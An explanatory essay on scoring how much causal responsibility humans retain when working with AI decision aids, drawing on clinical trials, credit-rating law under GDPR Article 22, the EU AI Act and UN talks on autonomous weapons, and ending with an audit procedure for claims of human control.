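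AI can raise accuracy and still leave people worse at recognising their errors. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system called RaDaR. The 36 physicians who completed the trial with RaDaR were correct about 49% of the time, significantly more often than the 40 who completed it without RaDaR. But when physicians using RaDaR were wrong, they were more often highly confident than those without it. A confident doctor may be less likely to ask for the second opinion that would catch the mistake.

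Doctors also keep many of their first answers. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI advice led individual doctors to correct 35% to 47% of their initial errors. The AI probably made some of the remaining errors too. The doctors also occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, so they trusted the AI too little in some cases and too much in others.

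### Changing the design

Douer and Meyer say that people have a significant share only when they add to or exceed what the machine can do, for example because they have independent information or are better at selecting actions. A designer can try to create those conditions. The table compares several ways to run the factory with the weak inspector and the strong aid. The inspector is rational in every row except the second.

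| Design | Points per item | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Aid advises on every item | 0.71 | 12% |
| The same, with an inspector like the students | 0.62 | About 45% |
| Inspector also gets an independent gauge | 0.74 | 28% |
| Aid gets the gauge and decides alone | 0.75 | 0% |
| Aid passes on its least certain 15% of items | 0.73 | 15% |
| A weaker aid (d′ = 1) advises | 0.38 | 69% |
| Inspector works without an aid | 0.26 | 100% |
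| Aid decides alone | 0.70 | 0% |

The gauge in the third row measures something new, such as weight, and distinguishes defective items as well as the inspector's eyes do. It raises the inspector's combined d′ from 1 to 1.41. Here share and performance rise together, as one would hope. The share more than doubles, and the inspector now adds 36 points per 1,000 items instead of 7.

But the factory could connect the same gauge to the aid instead. The aid alone would then earn 0.75, slightly more than the inspector and the aid earn together when the inspector has the gauge. This is because the aid can combine both measurements in full, whereas the inspector sees the aid's measurement only as a red or green light. Giving information to the human therefore makes most sense when that information is hard to give to the machine, such as what a patient says in conversation or what a colleague at the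 dairy remembers about a container.

The aid can instead sort the clear cases itself and pass on only the difficult ones, giving the inspector the 15% of items closest to its cutoff, without a coloured light. The aid would get only 60% of these right, while the inspector gets 69% right from the rectangle alone. The inspector adds about 32 points per 1,000 items this way, more than four times as much as by reviewing every item. The human share hardly changes, because the inspector has no influence on the other 85%.

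This depends on the aid identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong, and on the inspector not being prone to the same mistakes. If both tend to misjudge poor photographs, passing those on gains little. Research on teams offers some support for dividing the work. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned humans and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those, combinations did better than either alone, by 0.22 on average, but with so few experiments the difference could easily be due to chance. The 2026 update found better results where there was some division of labour, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

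A person can also set the machine's goals. Suppose the strong aid is set to a criterion of 0.03 instead of 1, so that it raises far too many false alarms for this factory. It earns 0.22 points per item when it decides alone. A rational inspector who compensates for the bad setting raises the score to 0.42 and has a share of 73%. A manager who corrects the setting raises the score to 0.70 without any inspector.

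The manager's single decision adds 0.48 points on every later item, nearly 70 times what the inspector adds to the corrected aid. Yet if the aid then decides alone, the responsibility score is 0, because the formula compares the final action with the aid's selection, and these are always the same, whoever chose the setting. An organisation that wants people to control its goals therefore can't use this score to check whether they do.

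Restricting the machine raises the human share most reliably, but going back to the weaker aid loses the factory 0.33 points per item, nearly half of what it earns with the strong one. Feedback probably lowers the share, since it led Wiczorek and Meyer's students to follow the strong aid more closely and make better decisions.

### Autonomy, restriction and the course in between

Douer and Meyer expect that future weapons will almost certainly be better than people at distinguishing combatants from non-combatants and at judging the risk to civilians. They think society will then have to choose between letting such systems act without a human operator and limiting how far they develop and where people use them. They warn that if society instead builds ever more capable systems and keeps a human in the loop, the human may be there only to satisfy regulations, with no real effect on how the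 system performs.

The factory example supports the warning about performance. Even a perfectly rational inspector adds less than 1 point per 1,000 items when working with an aid whose d′ is 3, which is unlikely to cover the inspector's wages. The students' results also support Douer and Meyer's other worry, that people who contribute little will interfere too much. With the students, the factory earned about 80 fewer points per 1,000 items than it would have with the aid alone.

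There is also evidence of people making too little effort. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Restricting automation may therefore sometimes harm results less than the factory calculation suggests, because that calculation assumes a rational inspector and leaves out the laziness the recruiters evidently showed.

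One argument for keeping the human is that the light might occasionally break down and show colours at random. Following it would then lose 0.2 points per item, while an inspector who noticed at once and judged the rectangles instead would earn 0.26. If we ignore wages, a rational inspector is therefore useful however rare the breakdowns are. An inspector who interfered as much as the students did would be worth keeping only if the light were broken at least about 15% of the time.

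In a weapon or a chemical plant, a single breakdown can do so much harm that it is worth keeping a person as a backup even if breakdowns are very rare. But that person has to notice the fault and still be able to do the job. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled don't establish whether people keep their skills after long periods of working with AI.

Several designs lie between autonomy and restriction, so the choice is also less stark than Douer and Meyer suggest. With the d′ 3 aid, the factory could send the weak inspector only the 7% of items that are hardest for the aid to classify. The inspector would then add about 16 points per 1,000 items, compared with less than 1 when reviewing everything. This gain also shrinks as the aid improves, but much more slowly. Alternatively, people could set the machine's goals and leave the individual cases to it.

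Their warning is therefore convincing for one common arrangement, in which a person approves every decision of a machine that is much better at the task and has the same information. It is weaker if the person knows something the machine doesn't or takes over the cases it can't handle.

### When the person's own preference is the right answer

For some decisions, the correct answer depends on what a particular person wants, unlike the items discussed so far, which were defective or intact regardless of what the inspector thought. Suppose an AI proposes one of two kitchen designs and the customer, who is equally likely to want either, makes the final choice. If the AI can only guess, the customer's share of responsibility is 100%. If it learns to predict the customer's choice 90% of the time, the share falls to 47%, and at 99% to 8%.

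The share falls here for the same reason as in the factory, but the customer can't be wrong about which design they want, so every departure from the AI's proposal is an improvement. The weak inspector who overrules a strong aid, by contrast, is wrong about 40% of the time. A low share is therefore a much better reason to take the final decision away from the inspector than from the customer.

The 2024 review gives some support to this distinction. When people chose from fixed options, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size 0.27). In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, they did better together than either did alone (effect size 0.19), though this gain, taken by itself, could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think a person can supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in the routine details.

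Relative ability could explain part of the difference. In the 2026 update, AI alone was much better than humans at making decisions but about equal at creating things. If AI becomes better at creating things too, human–AI combinations may start to lose their advantage where outside judges score the results, but they should lose less of it where the user decides what counts as good.

Many important decisions mix the two kinds of question. Whether a tumour is malignant has a correct answer, but whether a patient should accept a painful treatment for a small chance of a longer life depends partly on the patient. In the weapon example, whether an object is a military truck is a question of fact, but how many missed targets to accept to avoid killing one civilian is not. Douer and Meyer note that the payoffs might represent the values of the operator, the designer or the organisation that deploys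 the weapon.

A difference in values keeps the human share high only while the machine lacks the human's values. One ratio of costs captures the factory inspector's preferences, and a manager can enter it once. Patients' wishes are harder to enter in advance because they differ from person to person and can change during an illness. Even if an AI predicted them correctly for 99 patients in 100, a hospital that stopped asking would give the hundredth a treatment they would have refused.

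## Judging a claim that humans remain in control

Organisations that use automated systems often promise that a human remains in control. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and others have called for "meaningful human control" of weapons, under which commanders and operators know enough to make conscious decisions and can step in when necessary. Douer and Meyer assume that such control requires the human to have some causal responsibility for the outcome, and they offer their score as an estimate of how meaningful a person's involvement is.

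### Whether control requires a causal share

The premise is hard to deny in an extreme case like that of the operator in the windowless room, who could refuse to press the button but never learns anything that would be a reason to refuse. More training or a written power of veto would change nothing, because the operator would still have no information on which to base a decision.

It also helps expose promises of human control that an organisation can meet formally without giving people much control. A regulator who reads only the job description can't tell the factory where a rational inspector's share of responsibility is 69% from the one where it is 12%. For this reason, Douer and Meyer call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop misleading, and think such policies can't guide decisions about how to involve people.

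They claim only that a causal share is necessary for control, not sufficient. So a high score alone doesn't prove that humans are in control, as the example of the inspector with the coin showed. But if a causal share is necessary, a score of 0 should rule control out.

A score of 0 does not show whether a human could have intervened. For example, a safety driver in a self-driving test car might take the wheel only when the car makes a mistake. If the car makes none for a month, the driver never touches the wheel, and the month's log gives a score of 0. The log would be exactly the same whether the driver was attentive and could have stopped the car at any moment or slept through the whole month.

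The score measures the control that people exercised in the cases that came up, while people who ask for human control usually want someone to be able to intervene. The premise holds if "some causal responsibility" means the ability to intervene, since a driver who couldn't change anything even when the car went wrong would have no control. But an auditor can't establish that ability from an ordinary log, and has to look at what happens when the machine fails, if necessary by making it fail in a safe test.

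### Control by the whole system

Another objection is that the operator may be the wrong person to look at. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes an account by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that judges the whole system. They adapted it from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for what they do if they can recognise and respond to reasons, and if the decision is their own and not the product of something like drugs or brainwashing.

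The account has two conditions. One, called "tracking", requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. These reasons include goals, plans, norms and values. Kozlovski's example is a passenger in a self-driving car who wants to get home in time for a football match. The car should hurry, but it shouldn't take sharp turns at high speed, and it should stop at a stop sign even if the passenger usually ignores it.

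Under "tracing", at least one person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it. The system here includes the car, its driver, and the surrounding traffic, laws and institutions. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski explains that picking the test driver or a software engineer to take responsibility would not satisfy tracing, because that person needs the right physical and mental training and a design that makes it feasible to act.

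By these standards, the dairy with the 30 milk containers could be under meaningful human control even though the operator's theoretical share is 0. Flushing after every alert fits the dairy's reasons, which are to clean the containers promptly and waste little milk. A manager who knew how rarely the sensors fail could understand that policy and answer for it. The dairy may not have had such a manager, because its quality manager preferred to check whenever she was in doubt.

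The account gives no number, and Kozlovski notes that it deliberately does not specify how much the responsible person has to understand. When the system is defined this broadly, an organisation can probably always find somebody who understood it well enough. Measurement can help to test a claim that a particular person satisfies tracing. If a company names the operator, and the operator fails to catch planted errors, the company has named the wrong person.

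Kozlovski's own objection is that sometimes, even after someone has weighed all the reasons, no single action is rationally preferable. He argues that this is a problem for both tracking and tracing.

One of his characters, Herbert, is an HR executive who hires Abigail and turns down April. Suppose that Abigail has more experience, April has more original ideas, and neither is the better candidate overall. A hiring program that always recommends experience and one that always recommends originality both respond to a relevant reason, so tracking favours neither. If Herbert accepts every recommendation from the first program, his only explanation for choosing Abigail is that the program recommended her. Over hundreds of vacancies, candidates like April would lose every time, though nobody decided that experience matters more.

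A responsibility score for the evenly matched cases would show whether Herbert or the program breaks the ties. If his share is close to 0, the company could ask him to choose without seeing a recommendation, or have someone set the tie-breaking rule openly. The auditor would first have to identify the evenly matched cases, which no log records.

### Shares for designers and commanders

If control lies partly with designers and commanders, an analyst could use the formula to calculate a share for them too, because the analyst decides which variables belong to the machine.

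In a hypothetical company, every factory lets the accurate aid from the factory example, with a d′ of 2.3, decide alone. Half of the factories set its criterion to 1, and the other half set it to 0.03, which produces many false alarms. Within each factory, the colour of the light determines the result, so the human share is 0. But if only the aid's raw measurement counts as the machine's part, and the choice of criterion counts as the manager's, the managers' share across the company is 37%. For about 36% of items, the measurement falls between the two cutoffs, so the manager's setting determines whether the factory rejects the item.

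That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the factories split evenly. If 90% of them used a criterion of 1 and only 10% used 0.03, the managers' share would be 17%, even though each setting would affect every item exactly as before. A designer who makes a single choice for a single product leaves no variation, so the analyst would have to invent probabilities for the choices the designer might have made. Directly comparing the results under each setting, as Qi and colleagues do, would be easier to defend.

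Commanders make more decisions, so their share is easier to calculate. Suppose a weapon classifies one object in five as a target and attacks all of those, but only on missions for which a commander has activated it. A commander who activates it on half of the missions, regardless of what it would find there, has a 43% share of the responsibility for whether it attacks a given object. If the commander activates it on 95% of missions, the share falls to 8%. Neither percentage measures what the commander knew about the objects.

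The analyst would also need data that armies and companies seldom keep. For the commander, the analyst would need the classifications the weapon would have made on missions when it was switched off. Getting these would require a simulation or running the weapon's sensors with the weapon disconnected. For the designer, the analyst would need the raw measurements, plus either records from many sites with different settings or a replay of the same measurements under each setting.

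Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons asked governments whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. If they can, the operator's share of responsibility is only part of the evidence on whether humans remain in control.

### Credit ratings and Article 22 of the GDPR

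The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must usually let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

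Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision with only token human approval is still solely automated. This applies when an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it. A real reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The test of actual influence is close to what the responsibility score measures.

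The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor rating from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. The Court had to decide whether SCHUFA had made a decision, since the lender took the final step. It held that producing the rating is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor rating almost always leads to refusal.

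The Court set no percentage, and an average score could easily miss the point. Suppose a bank's records for 1,000 applications look like this:

| | Refused | Granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor rating | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| Good enough rating | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Total | 396 | 604 | 1,000 |

The formula gives the bank's staff a share of 70%, because it is impossible to tell from the rating alone which of the 800 better-rated applicants they will refuse. Yet the bank refuses 98% of applicants with a poor rating. If it had granted the other 800 applications, the share would have been 4%, even though nothing would have changed for the people with poor ratings. A regulator should therefore look at those people separately. The uncertainty about the bank's decision is only 0.14 bits for them, compared with 0.81 bits for the others.

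A result that close to 0 would be good evidence that the bank draws strongly on the rating. It would not show a breach of Article 22, because one of the exceptions may apply. But someone would have to justify the automated decision under an exception and provide the safeguards, and after the SCHUFA judgment this may be the rating agency.

A larger share wouldn't show that the bank complies, either. Staff could raise it by approving a few poorly rated applicants at random. The regulator should ask for the files on some of the four who got loans, to see what the reviewer knew that the rating left out. It should also ask for every other automated rule in the process. If a computer refused the 200 better-rated applicants because of an income limit, the bank's staff contributed nothing to those refusals, and 70% is the computer's work.

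In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. Whether the article applies would still depend on whether a decision is based solely on automated processing, so regulators would still have to establish how much influence the human had.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

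These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them, The National Law Review reported. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

A near-zero score wouldn't breach Article 14, which requires that people be able to override the system but doesn't require them to do so often. A rational inspector with an aid whose d′ is 3 has a 2% share of responsibility and is overseeing the aid as well as anyone with the same eyesight could. Still, a score that low is a good reason to ask how the provider knows that people would notice a serious error.

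A test with planted errors would be the most useful evidence. The organisation mixes in cases where the system is wrong and an attentive person could spot the error from the information on screen, then intercepts them before they affect anyone. If an overseer catches none of 50, their true detection rate is very likely below 6%. If they catch 45, a low score in daily work is much less worrying.

A regulator could also ask for the theoretical share, to see whether overseers depart from the system more or less than they should. Calculating it requires the system's accuracy, which providers must already state in the instructions, and a measure of how well people do the task without the system, which a regulator would probably have to request separately.

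Article 14 has a stricter rule for AI that identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The score can change completely depending on which cases the log includes. Suppose the system scans 10,000 faces and reports 100 matches. The reviewers confirm 98, and nobody acts on the other 9,900 faces.

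If the officers log only the matches, the system's output is the same in every row and can't help predict which matches they confirm. The formula then gives them a share of 100%, compared with 2% when the log includes all 10,000 faces. An organisation could leave out the cases its system didn't flag and report a share of 100% for people who approve nearly everything. A list of strikes that military operators approved or rejected would have the same fault.

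### Judgement over weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Neither version requires an operator to approve each attack.

The earlier policy, set out in a 2012 directive, was looser than Douer and Meyer's description suggests. They describe it as restricting supervised autonomous weapons to local defence and fully autonomous ones to non-lethal force. The directive let those uses skip a special review by senior officials, who could approve other uses.

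A weapon could still comply with the directive if its operator's share of responsibility were near 0, because the "appropriate" judgement could be a commander's decision about where and when to activate it. A reviewer could calculate the operator's theoretical share from trials and, if it is small, ask the designers whose judgement they are relying on. If they name the commander, the reviewer should find out what the commander would know about the area and how often commanders in exercises decide against activating the weapon.

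The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report with elements for possible future rules. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition. It covers any combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

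This definition depends on what the weapon can do. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair stressed that the weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter. The same weapon could therefore fall under the definition whether an army's operators approve every shot or none. The responsibility score would differ between those two cases because it measures how people use the weapon.

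The human share of responsibility could be difficult to calculate because, according to EJIL: Talk!, it is unclear where the weapon system ends. Earlier drafts covered functionally integrated components, which would have excluded a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery but isn't needed to fire. The adopted text covers components that operate together. In a network, the sensor that finds a target and the computer that validates it may change from one attack to the next. An analyst would have to record which components took part in each attack, or the human share could come out too high.

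On control itself, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists what a late draft required:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- limits on the scale, targets, time, area and number of attacks
- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

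None of these would require an operator to influence individual attacks. A weapon that chose every target itself, within the area and time a commander had set, could meet them all with an operator share of 0. Turkey said for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Russia wants states to choose the forms of control themselves, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

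The adopted report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The ICRC had asked states to keep these requirements, which its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) connects to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The loss of traceability matters most for measuring human control, because without a record of what the weapon detected and what people did, nobody outside the army can calculate the human share of responsibility.

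An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), also asked states to prevent automation bias as far as possible. A low measured human share of responsibility would be poor evidence of such bias unless states compared it with the theoretical share.

The treaty's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and have two years to do so. Government experts will recommend whether the result should be binding, according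 to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a weapon with a near-zero score would not breach one, though the existing laws of war still apply to it. A government could already use the score in the legal review of new weapons that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of its parties.

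### A short audit

An auditor can use much the same procedure for a bank, a hospital or an army.

1. **Get the claim in writing.** Ask the organisation who is in control and of which action before looking at any data. Otherwise it can name the commander once the operator's share turns out to be small.
2. **Request the full log.** It should include the cases the machine did not flag, every automated result that could have affected the action, the final action, the person who took it and the time they spent. It should also show when anyone changed the software or a threshold, and the true state of each case where someone later found out.
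3. **Calculate the shares.** Work out the measured share for each person over a stable period, preferably from several hundred decisions. Look separately at each result the machine can give, as with the poor credit ratings. Then calculate the theoretical share from the machine's accuracy and the person's ability without it.
4. **Examine the departures.** Find out how often the person was right to overrule the machine, and whether the two together make fewer costly errors than the machine alone. Check the workload as well. Someone who approves 1,200 cases in an eight-hour shift has 24 seconds for each.
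5. **Plant errors.** Include faults that the person is supposed to catch, at ordinary times and late in a shift.
6. **Follow the decisions upwards.** Ask who set the thresholds and the limits on use, what they knew, and whether they have ever changed a setting or refused to use the system.

Suppose an operator's measured and theoretical shares are both 2%. If the operator catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the organisation can fairly call the operator a backup, but not the main source of its decisions. If the operator catches none, the organisation should stop describing the operator's approval as a safeguard against errors of that kind. People higher up may still be in control, and the evidence for that would come from the sixth step.

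Neither result shows that the operator was negligent, because a perfectly rational person might have the same share or might have had no chance to see the faults. A low share also doesn't excuse an operator who ignored a clear duty to act. A large share doesn't prove good decisions or legal compliance, and an average over hundreds of cases can't establish who caused a particular accident.
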